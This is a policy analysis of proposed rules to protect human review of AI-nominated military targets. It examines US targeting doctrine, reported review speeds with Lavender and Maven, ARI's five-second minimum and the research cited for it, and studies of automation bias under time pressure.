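# Minimum review times, workload caps and corroboration rules for AI-nominated military targets

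## How an AI-nominated target reaches a human reviewer

Armed forces have begun to use software that searches intelligence for possible targets and sends them to a person for approval. A machine-nominated target is a person, object or place that such software has proposed and no human has yet approved. The software counts as a decision-support system if it only gathers, ranks or recommends and leaves the decision to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself. With decision-support software, the decision rests with the reviewer, the analyst, officer or commander who accepts or rejects the nomination. Reports from Gaza since 2023 and from Iran in 2026 have raised doubts about how much checking reviewers do when they receive hundreds of nominations.

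Three kinds of rule might protect human checking of AI-nominated targets. A minimum review time would require that a set period pass, or that a reviewer spend a set period examining the target, before approval. A workload cap would limit how many nominations one reviewer may decide in an hour, a shift or a day. An independent corroboration rule would require someone to confirm each target with evidence that does not come from the model or rely on the data the model used. Some versions exist as bill text or published proposals, and others are only suggestions. Judging any of them requires knowing where the reviewer sits in the targeting process, what other people have already checked by then, and what the much-quoted speeds measure.

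### From sensor data to approval

The American process is the best example because it is unusually well documented. Suppose military trucks have started parking every night at a warehouse outside a city, and a satellite and a drone have both recorded them.

Software will probably process those images before any analyst looks at them. The US military's main tool for this is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets in the imagery with yellow boxes on the user's screen. Large language models can then search thousands of these detections for patterns over time, such as the trucks returning each night. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the platform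 also ranks the means of attack, using an algorithm that compares the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen.

An analyst makes the first human check by confirming or rejecting the AI's label. This check can catch the AI's mistakes. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. But the check covers only the label, so an analyst who agrees that the yellow box contains a truck has not yet established who uses the warehouse or who sleeps next door.

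The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) lists, in order, the formal steps for addressing those questions. Any combatant command, service or agency can nominate the warehouse for development. Analysts then build an electronic target folder, which records what the place is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and what other facilities are nearby. The joint force commander must set up a quality-control process with an independent review of the folder. A folder that falls short of the standard goes back to the analysts with detailed feedback.

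A folder that passes goes to vetting, where specialists from the wider intelligence community assess whether the evidence is accurate and how confident anyone should be that the warehouse is used as the folder describes. They need a reasonably complete file. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes the rule that a folder lacking even minimal collateral damage considerations "should not be vetted". Vetting is the step closest to what people usually mean by checking a target, but commanders may skip it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against skipping it and warn that doing so may significantly increase operational risk. The 2016 edition also introduced a defined timeframe for "expedited" vetting. US practice therefore already includes a set time for a check, though presumably as a deadline, which serves the opposite purpose from a minimum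 review time.

The next step is validation, which determines whether striking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation and a validation authority decides. The joint force commander carries the ultimate responsibility but can delegate the decision to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. The warehouse is officially called a "target" only after it has been validated. Validation happens twice, first for planning and again, closer to the strike, for engagement.

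How much lawyers see in practice is less clear than the manual suggests. Cox, a former military lawyer, commented beneath *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article by the war-crimes researcher Elliott on Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Cox objected that not every file requires a lawyer's review, and that reviewing every one is a best practice when staffing allows. Cox recalled taking part in thousands of such reviews, very often finding problems that a non-specialist would have missed, and on several occasions averting a strike that would have killed or injured civilians. This is one person's account, but it is direct testimony that a late human check can catch problems that earlier checks missed.

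The collateral damage estimate predicts how much incidental harm a given weapon would cause if used on a given building, so it is part of choosing the weapon. According to Cox, the full formal method is mandatory only for planned attacks. For urgent attacks, somebody in the field performs a shortened version. Attacks in defence of troops require no formal estimate, though the law of war still applies to them. Finally, the commander or a delegate approves a prioritised list of targets, planners assign aircraft or other forces, and the unit that will carry out the strike does its own detailed planning.

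By this point, several people have reviewed the warehouse, each to answer a different question, which makes a rule about "the reviewer" hard to draft. A mandatory ten-minute examination would mean something different for the analyst who confirms the yellow box than for the general who signs the list.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

This process assumes there is time to complete it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the general US doctrine on joint targeting, divides attacks by timing. Deliberate targeting covers attacks planned in advance on targets that have normally gone through vetting and validation. Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late, or not selected in time, for the current planning cycle, and usually takes place within the 24-hour period already under way. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives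 72 hours as the decades-old timeline for planning a day's air sorties and suggests that decision-support software offers a chance to revisit it.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, planners can handle most mobile targets deliberately, so it is a mistake to equate deliberate targets with buildings and dynamic ones with vehicles. The two categories also overlap. An "on-call" target goes through full deliberate planning, but the strike follows the dynamic procedure once somebody locates the target. An "unscheduled" target may already be on a validated list but not in today's plan. Only an "unanticipated" target starts with no folder and no earlier validation.

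For that last group, the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result) may have to fit into minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the same general standards of diligence apply, but they accept less detail. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, and in practice the people under time pressure decide what is enough. The doctrine as a whole also allows commanders to depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it.

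### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing how to attack, and must refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate (the test of proportionality). Israel and the United States have never ratified the Protocol, but neither military claims to be exempt from such duties. The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that it strikes in accordance with the rules of proportionality and precautions in attack, and American target validation requires compliance with the law of war.

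Article 57 sets no minimum review time. States generally read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, so an officer might have to spend hours checking a warehouse on next week's list but far less time on a rocket crew that is about to fire. Outside observers therefore cannot conclude that a review was unlawful just because it was short. Twenty seconds could be adequate if colleagues had already verified the target thoroughly and the last reviewer only had to confirm that nothing had changed, but it would be very hard to defend as the entire verification. A statutory minimum would add a new legal requirement, and an officer who met it could still have failed to do everything feasible.

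A model that marks a man as a probable fighter gives the commander at best half of the necessary information. Proportionality also depends on who else is in the house, and the nomination often contains no evidence about that.

### The reporting from Gaza

Abraham (2024), writing for +972 and Local Call, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said a system named Lavender marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just enough to check that the person was male. The officers believed the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Early in the war, according to Abraham, the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or the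 reasons for a nomination.

A second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings and structures. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. It also reported the military's claim that the Gospel had helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Tech Brew repeats figures from a former Israeli chief of staff, who said one such system produced around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. The daily figure measures how many targets were nominated for review, not how reviewers handled them.

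The 20-second figure, now the most familiar number in the debate, comes from a single anonymous officer. Later in the same month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* went further than the original by attributing it to "intelligence officers" in the plural. In the officer's account, as Common Dreams reproduced it, officers at first checked that the machine had not become confused and only later came to rely on it. The officer handled "dozens" of targets a day this way, and permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The 20 seconds therefore covered only the check of the person's identity, and someone was supposed to assess the danger to bystanders separately.

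At 20 seconds each, three dozen targets take twelve minutes to review. The officer may have had many other duties, but by this account the number of Lavender nominations alone did not require such short reviews.

The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even against contrary evidence. This fits the officer's claim to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". But Abraham also reported that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. If so, the command had permitted the cursory check, and explaining it by operators' inattention would miss much of what went wrong.

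The IDF rejected this account in its reply to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said that under its directives analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the definitions in international law and the military's additional restrictions. Its procedures also require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected collateral damage for each target.

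Elliott noticed that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review in this reply. He argued that the two accounts can mostly be reconciled, because the military described how the process is supposed to work and the officers described how people used the tools in the first weeks. That seems the most plausible reading, though no outsider can confirm it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concedes that the reported claims are impossible to assess fully without access to the Israeli systems. Cox was harsher about the reliance on unnamed sources, and thought it just as reasonable to infer that the Israeli military had used the technology to comply with the law and improve its targeting. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, say the machine contributes at a very preliminary stage, and that legal advisers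 and more senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations in a "target room". According to Mimran, they sometimes send targets back.

Elliott also used the Israeli air force's announcements to calculate a rate for the whole force of about 36 targets an hour, or 3,600 in the first 100 hours of bombing. He thought it implausible that the available lawyers could have reviewed targets diligently at that pace. But he allowed that some of the targets were probably known Hamas sites that officers had validated earlier, in which case the new work on them would have been to update the collateral damage estimate.

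### The Maven and Iran figures

Bloomberg has reported 80 sign-offs an hour with Maven, the American system, compared with 30 without it. Spread evenly, that is 45 seconds per target, down from two minutes. These figures don't come from a published trial, and a sign-off may mean anything from confirming a label to approving a strike.

The missing 75 seconds did not necessarily come out of the checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of Project Maven, from which the platform grew, estimated in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. If software assembles the data, a reviewer could work much faster and still think for just as long about each target. CSIS takes this view and holds that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. But Katrina Manson,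 a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, warns that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding. GZERO Media (2026) reports this warning and her figures of about 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added to the system and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS and Manson could both be right, since the time saved on gathering data goes into scrutiny only if commanders do not use it to pursue more targets.

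The largest numbers come from the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Just Security gives the same total and tenfold increase, but for targets the military reportedly "selected". The difference matters because a count of strikes leaves out any targets that were selected but that reviewers then rejected.

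The other Iran figure is better supported. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI that AI had helped to "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic. The declaration is good evidence of how many targets the military attacked, but no evidence of how anyone reviewed them. The 2,000 targets average about 21 an hour and the first day's 1,000 about 42, but these rates are for the entire force, and the number of reviewers is unknown.

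### What lay behind each approval

Much depends on how many of those targets had been developed in advance. American regional commands maintain target databases and folders for their areas in peacetime, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff give ballistic missiles as an example of a threat these would cover. The opening strikes on Iran very likely drew heavily on such files. A thousand targets that analysts had developed over several years and rechecked that week would be far less alarming than a thousand that software had found that morning, and the published totals are consistent with either case or any mixture of the two. Older target files are not necessarily reliable, however. According to the reporting that Just Security cites, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on an elementary school in Minab.

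It is also unclear how many people had looked at each target. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Many of those 2,000 were presumably moving data between incompatible systems, so their absence need not mean fewer checks. But people doing such routine work sometimes notice errors in a file, and a cell of 20 has fewer chances to catch them. The risk of a 45-second review therefore depends heavily on whether other people have already looked at the target.

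The rejection rate may be the most useful figure missing from the public accounts. Mimran's remark that supervisors sometimes return targets is about as close as they come to one. None of the speeds above comes with a count of nominations refused, or of refusals that later proved correct. Without those counts, it is hard to tell whether a fast reviewer is competent or is approving targets without checking them. Just Security reviewed the military AI bills that US senators introduced in May and June 2026 and found that nearly all of them require human control in some form, but that they leave open how much time, information and independence a person needs for that control to work.

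## Proposals for a minimum review time

Lawmakers could guarantee reviewers some time in at least three ways. They could lock the approve button for a set period, require a set period of recorded examination, or impose a duty to allow "sufficient" time without specifying how much. Each could be called a minimum review time, but they guarantee different things.

### A delay, a log or a duty

In the warehouse example, the first design shows the reviewer the nomination but keeps the approve button disabled for, say, two minutes. This is simple to build and prevents faster approvals, but the reviewer can answer email during the wait instead of reading the file. A reviewer with thirty nominations could also open them all at once, so that the rule delays the whole batch by only two minutes. The drafters could prevent this by allowing each reviewer only one open nomination at a time, but that would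 be nearly the same as a workload cap of thirty an hour.

Under the second design, the clock runs only while the reviewer has the file open, and the software might also record whether the reviewer looked at the imagery, the intelligence behind the nomination and the collateral damage estimate. This guarantees that the evidence was in front of a person for the required time. It also leaves a record for investigators, though the record cannot show whether the person was thinking. The design sets the same minimum for an analyst who has watched the target for a year as for one who has never seen it.

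A duty to allow sufficient time avoids that problem because the time required can vary with the target. Article 57's duty to do everything feasible already comes close to this. But the commander who wants the strike usually also judges how much time is enough, and no one present can identify exactly when he has broken the rule. Such a duty would mostly matter in a later investigation, or to a reviewer who needed a reason to refuse to be rushed.

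These designs are at different stages. An advocacy group has published a proposal of the first kind that specifies a number. The third resembles wording already in American policy, although that wording concerns judgment and does not mention time. The 2026 Senate bills still do not include a minimum period of recorded examination.

### The five-second window

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, urged Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. ARI compares this notice requirement to existing notification rules for cyber operations and covert action. The rule would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

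The policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik writes in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that the window would, by default, apply to lethal decisions against people or platforms, such as vehicles, ships and aircraft, when the engagement is not time-critical. Her examples of excluded systems include Trophy, which protects vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and missiles within milliseconds, and systems that shoot down artillery and mortar rounds in flight.

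She also describes the window slightly differently, requiring five seconds to pass between the machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. An operator could therefore approve after one second, and the military would still comply if it waited another four before engaging. Those four seconds would have some value as a chance to call off the attack, but they would not give the operator more time to think before approving it.

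A bill would also have to specify whether an attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, for example because they are distracted. ARI evidently wants inaction to stop the attack, because it says the window would make semi-autonomous operation the legal default, and it describes a semi-autonomous system as one that stops and waits for human approval. A delay alone would not achieve that, so the statute would also have to require approval.

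The most useful part of ARI's proposal may be that it shifts the burden of justification. At present, someone who objects to taking the human out of an engagement has to explain why a human is needed. Under ARI's rule, the military would have to justify the removal through a waiver or an exclusion. This shift would work about as well with a minimum of four or eight seconds as with five.

### How ARI arrived at five seconds

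ARI insists that the five-second figure is not arbitrary. It says people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven. Viteznik adds an upper limit of ten seconds, beyond which waiting can do real harm. She places five seconds "in the middle of the band" of useful times, while the April paper describes it as the lower bound of the range in which human judgment is possible.

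The figures of three and seven are based on research about drivers who must take back control from an automated car. In ARI's main source, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic with four or six surrounding cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Afterwards the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road from memory and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own.

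How long people needed depended on what they had to judge. They estimated the number of cars about as accurately after seven seconds as after twenty. Their estimates of the cars' positions improved until around twelve seconds, and their estimates of speed were still improving at twenty. ARI's seven-second figure therefore fits only the easier parts of the task. Speed arguably matters most, because a driver needs it to predict what will happen next.

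The three-second figure is harder to trace. Lu and colleagues found that participants did worse after one second than after three on several measures, but did not identify three seconds as a point below which awareness fails. The closest match is a pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over. The minimum was three seconds, but participants generally considered twelve enough, so the same pilot could have been cited for a twelve-second rule.

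None of the clips lasted five seconds, so the experiment did not test the proposed number. The clips also limited only how long participants could look at the scene, not how long they could take to reconstruct it, whereas an operator would have to look, decide and act within the window. Lu and colleagues warned that their results may underestimate the time people need, because the participants were alert young people at an engineering university who watched simple traffic and knew that a test was coming. They concluded that nobody could recommend one lead time for all situations, because the time required depends heavily on the complexity of the traffic.

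Other driving research gives ARI some support. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator study in which few drivers got safely through a hazard with two seconds' warning, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. But Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness, and a reviewer who has just turned from another screen is in no better position. Claims Journal (2017) reports an experiment in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton, who ran the experiment, advised designers to allow for the full range of drivers, not only the average one. Following that advice for weapons would mean a minimum much longer than five seconds.

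The ten-second limit is supported by less evidence. It comes from *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), which reports two experiments at Canada's defence research agency. Volunteers played an infantry soldier in a computer simulation and had to shoot enemies and spare friends as figures crossed their view one at a time. In the second experiment, they could consult a handheld map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. In two of the four rounds, the dots lagged ten seconds behind the soldiers' real positions.

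With the lagging map, the volunteers shot enemies at about the same rate but shot significantly more friends. They did no better in the round where the experimenters had told them about the lag.

The ten seconds in this experiment was the age of the information on the map. The volunteers did not have to wait that long before firing, and Bryant and Smith left response times out of their analysis. They called the choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary", although earlier exercises had used it as a target for updating such maps. The experiment can be relevant to review time only if the reviewer's information stops updating during the wait, because the reviewer would then be deciding on old data. If the information keeps updating, a longer wait may even reveal something new, such as a family walking into the warehouse.

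ARI would lose little by dropping the ten-second limit. Viteznik wants commanders to be free to require longer windows where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that waiting becomes harmful after ten seconds. She also argues for a short window because even five seconds would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that fire at machine speed, and she describes the delay as small enough to be "operationally cheap". That is a reasonable argument about what the military will accept, but it doesn't help determine how long a person needs.

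### Five seconds and a target file

A study of drivers, however good, would be a poor guide to reviewing the warehouse. Lu and colleagues use a standard model of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen. They acknowledge that their experiment mostly measured perception. A target reviewer needs all three, and much of the evidence isn't visible in any single scene.

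Checking the yellow box around a truck is a closer match, and the best comparison for it in Lu and colleagues' paper may be an older study of radiologists. After looking at X-rays for a quarter of a second, the radiologists found 70 percent of the obvious cancers and 30 percent of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98 and 74 percent respectively. Trained readers can evidently detect a lot at a glance, but the radiologists missed most of the subtle cancers, the cases where a second look is worth having.

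ARI designed its five-second minimum for autonomous engagement, where the alternative may be no human decision at all. The minimum is shorter than the 20 seconds that drew so much criticism in Gaza because it applies to a different act. It would be a very weak rule for machine-nominated targets. The Israeli officer's 20-second check lasted four times as long, and the 45-second average that Bloomberg's figures imply for Maven is nine times as long. A reviewer working at the limit could approve 720 targets an hour, or all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked in a little over 51 hours.

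The five-second minimum would also fail to protect the review of targets in deliberate (planned) targeting if the clock ran from the software's recommendation to the strike. The five seconds would pass while the folder sat in a queue, so the reviewer could approve it at a glance and a strike the next day would still comply. The clock would have to start when the reviewer opens the file and stop at the approval.

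In Viteznik's own example, an intelligence officer on a destroyer receives a recommendation to strike a fast attack craft, with a confidence score of 94 percent and the authorisation ready. The officer has no time to ask whether the radio emitter that the model linked to the vessel belongs to it, or whether the training data included that class of hull seen from that angle. These are the right questions, but probably no one could answer either in five seconds, and the second might require a call to the people who built the model.

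### The Patriot shootdowns

ARI's main evidence from combat comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When it shot down the first, a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds between the aircraft's detection and the missile's impact. ARI argues that with so little time, the system's automatic and manual modes were no different in practice.

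The Army responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. This didn't prevent the second shootdown. A tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status only as preparation, but the change automatically triggered an engagement. ARI relies on a study of the Patriot by John Hawley, who wrote that the director "either did not know that, or he did not remember" in the heat of the moment.

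These cases show that a procedure may include a human step without giving that person real control. They offer weaker support for a five-second minimum. If an operator can do nothing useful in a window of under ten seconds, half that time does not look like the remedy. The comparison isn't exact, because the ten seconds in the Tornado case ran until impact, while ARI's five would come before launch. Viteznik concedes that the incident does not prove five seconds would have prevented it, and says only that a minimum could make a fix possible. In the second shootdown, more time would have helped only if a different interface or better training had made the director aware that he was about to fire.

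It is also unclear whether the rule would apply to a Patriot. An air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles is a natural candidate for the exclusion of time-critical defensive systems. Viteznik lists Patriot among the systems that already leave their supervisors a few seconds, and she would exclude engagements of incoming munitions. Perhaps a Patriot would then be exempt when it fires at a missile and covered when it fires at an aircraft, but the exemption would depend on how the software classifies the target. If it misclassified a friendly jet as a missile, the operator would lose the protected seconds when they might have saved the crew.

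### ARI's reply

ARI anticipates much of this. It calls time a "necessary but insufficient condition", and says that operators also need training, screens that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. Viteznik describes the five seconds as "a floor, not a ceiling". The services could require more time wherever an error would be hard to reverse.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that five seconds is too short for a good decision, since ARI never claimed it was long enough. It is surely also right that training can't help a person who has no time to use it. The reply is a weaker defence of the specific number, because the research ARI cites doesn't establish how much time is necessary for drivers, let alone for people judging whether to kill someone. Whether extra time makes people better at catching a machine's errors is also a separate question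 from how quickly they can take in a scene.

A legal minimum of five seconds could also have the side effect of letting an officer who took six say that he exceeded the standard. ARI hopes the services would go beyond the minimum, and they may, but its proposal doesn't require them to.

### What existing policy and draft laws say

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but sets no minimum review time. Viteznik objects that an operator could satisfy this by merely scanning a recommendation. The wording is vague because the same policy has to cover weapons that work at very different speeds, but it gives the reviewer of a particular target no specific requirement to cite.

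The directive may also miss much of the software that nominates targets. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, whereas Maven's detection and ranking tools are decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the AI-enabled kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Its most recent update was in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, so the 2023 wording may soon be replaced.

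American allies use similar language. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. These are standards of quality, and an officer would need further guidance to derive a minimum review time from any of them.

The international debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states limit how long such weapons operate and ensure that people can intervene in time. A limit on operating time would not give an analyst more time to read a target's file. Governments have been negotiating a draft text on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose Review Conference meets in November 2026. Decision-support software falls largely outside the subject of those talks.

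The Senate bills of 2026, as Just Security describes them, are more detailed than the directive. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review, the closest any of the bills comes to requiring more time for difficult cases. This would help only if a person or the software detected the uncertainty, and models can report high confidence in wrong outputs. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require operators to assess outputs for compliance with American and international law. If taken seriously, that requirement would rule out a 20-second check of whether the target is male. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require commanders or operators to understand the context in which a weapon is operating, and relies on training and design to achieve this.

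Parts of this have moved into the annual defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June, drawing mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's version would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain the phrase through a list of required features. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Liang's account of the list includes no minimum review time. As described, the records would not cover the human review, but they could still be useful if a later rule required a recorded examination, because an investigator could then compare what the software had offered with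 what the reviewer opened.

The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its directive but leaves more of the content to the department. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* indicates, in discussing another Senate provision, that the two chambers had not settled the final act in early October 2026. ARI welcomed the Senate draft. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, praising the draft's provisions on model verification, privacy and incident reporting, but his statement does not mention the five-second window.

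## Whether more time helps people catch machine errors

A minimum review time is useful only if reviewers reject more of the machine's mistakes when they have more time. The driving studies behind the five-second proposal can't show this, because nobody in them received advice that might be wrong. Other researchers have deliberately given people wrong advice, and some have also varied the time allowed. Their results suggest that people with more time rely on the machine a little less. Whether they also catch more of its errors is less certain, and seems to depend on what they can examine during that time.

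None of these researchers tested trained targeting staff on a target folder. Most used faces, medical images or pictures of aircraft, so their findings apply reasonably well to an analyst confirming the yellow box around a truck, but poorly to vetting or legal review.

### Two seconds, five seconds and ten

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, ran the most direct test of short time limits. They recruited 129 US residents online and showed each of them 78 pairs of faces, some for two seconds, some for five and some for ten. After each pair vanished, participants said whether the two photos showed the same person, then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer of their own. They all knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

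Participants changed their answer in 17.7 percent of trials after a two-second look, 17.0 percent after five seconds and 14.8 percent after ten. The difference between two and five seconds was not statistically significant, but both differed significantly from ten. This weighs against a five-second minimum, though matching faces differs greatly from approving a strike.

Some of the extra switching was sensible, because people who had only glimpsed the faces made more mistakes for a mostly accurate machine to correct. The trials on which the machine was wrong are more important. On those trials, accuracy fell between the first and final answers by 44 percent in the two-second condition, 45 percent in the five-second condition and 31 percent in the ten-second condition. This is roughly what one would expect if time helps people to resist errors, but the pattern was not statistically significant.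 The system made only two errors at each time limit, which gave Hua and colleagues 258 judgments per condition to analyze. They also report that time pressure had no significant effect in an earlier version of the experiment, which used an easier set of faces.

Confidence also mattered. When the machine was wrong, participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the machine's answer in 33 percent of trials, compared with 6.7 percent for those who had been sure. Hard pairs probably caused both the doubt and the switching. Still, the result suggests that reviewers need time to form a view firm enough to keep when the machine gives a different answer.

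Specialists showed a similar tendency. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. Each person judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

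The researchers scored reliance from 0, for ignoring the AI, to 1, for fully adopting its estimate. A pathologist who estimated 20 percent alone, then moved to 30 percent after seeing the AI's estimate of 40 percent, would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

The researchers then counted how often a pathologist started on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold, which matters for DNA testing, and crossed to the wrong side after a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who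 judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, don't always give the same answer.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown imperfectly imitates hospital work, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting. A target reviewer with thirty nominations in the queue faces the same pressure, and a minimum time for each file would not shorten the queue.

Other research supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is not much stronger. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that over-reliance rose only marginally under time pressure when the AI's advice came after the person's own answer. Haste also causes mistakes when no machine is involved. A radiology review, *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of overlooking something by 25 percent.

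### How extra time could work

The usual explanation for these effects is anchoring. People start from the number or answer in front of them, adjust away from it, and stop once they reach something plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so a person in a hurry stops early and ends up too close to the starting point.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, turned this into a formula for a choice between two answers. A person's final odds are the product of three ratios, each raised to a power:

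final odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (machine ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence ratio measures how strongly the person's own reading of the file favours one answer, and the machine ratio measures how strongly the AI's output favours it. For a fully rational person, all three powers equal 1. In anchoring, β is greater than 1, so the person gives the AI's output more weight than they should.

Suppose an analyst starts with no opinion about whether a warehouse is military or civilian. The imagery favours civilian use by four to one, and the software's output favours military use by three to one. With the correct weights, the odds of military use are three to four, and the analyst rejects the nomination. If the analyst gives the machine double weight (β = 2), the odds become nine to four in favour, and the analyst approves it. Extra time helps if it brings β back towards 1 or lets the analyst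 find more in the imagery. But if the file contains only the machine's output, the evidence ratio is 1, and the analyst will agree with the machine for any positive β, however long the review lasts.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of time by showing online workers an AI's prediction of students' performance before they made their own. This is closer to target review than the face-matching experiment, because a reviewer normally sees the nomination before forming an opinion. With more time, the workers were better able to move away from the AI's prediction when they needed to.

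Their second experiment tested ways to divide limited time among cases. One policy gave people more time on cases where the AI reported low confidence and less on the others. Overall performance was about the same as under the alternative policies. But when the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the policy helped people abandon the AI's prediction, provided they could see the confidence level.

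This gives some support for a sliding minimum review time, with more time for doubtful nominations. Such a rule would share the weakness of Senator Gillibrand's bill, because reviewers would spend the least time on errors to which the software had assigned high confidence.

### Time imposed and time used

A rule can require a reviewer to spend two minutes, but the reviewer decides how to use them. Experiments in which people choose their own pace are therefore easy to misread as evidence about minimum review times. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated for longer were better at sticking to their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, but worse at accepting its advice when it was right.

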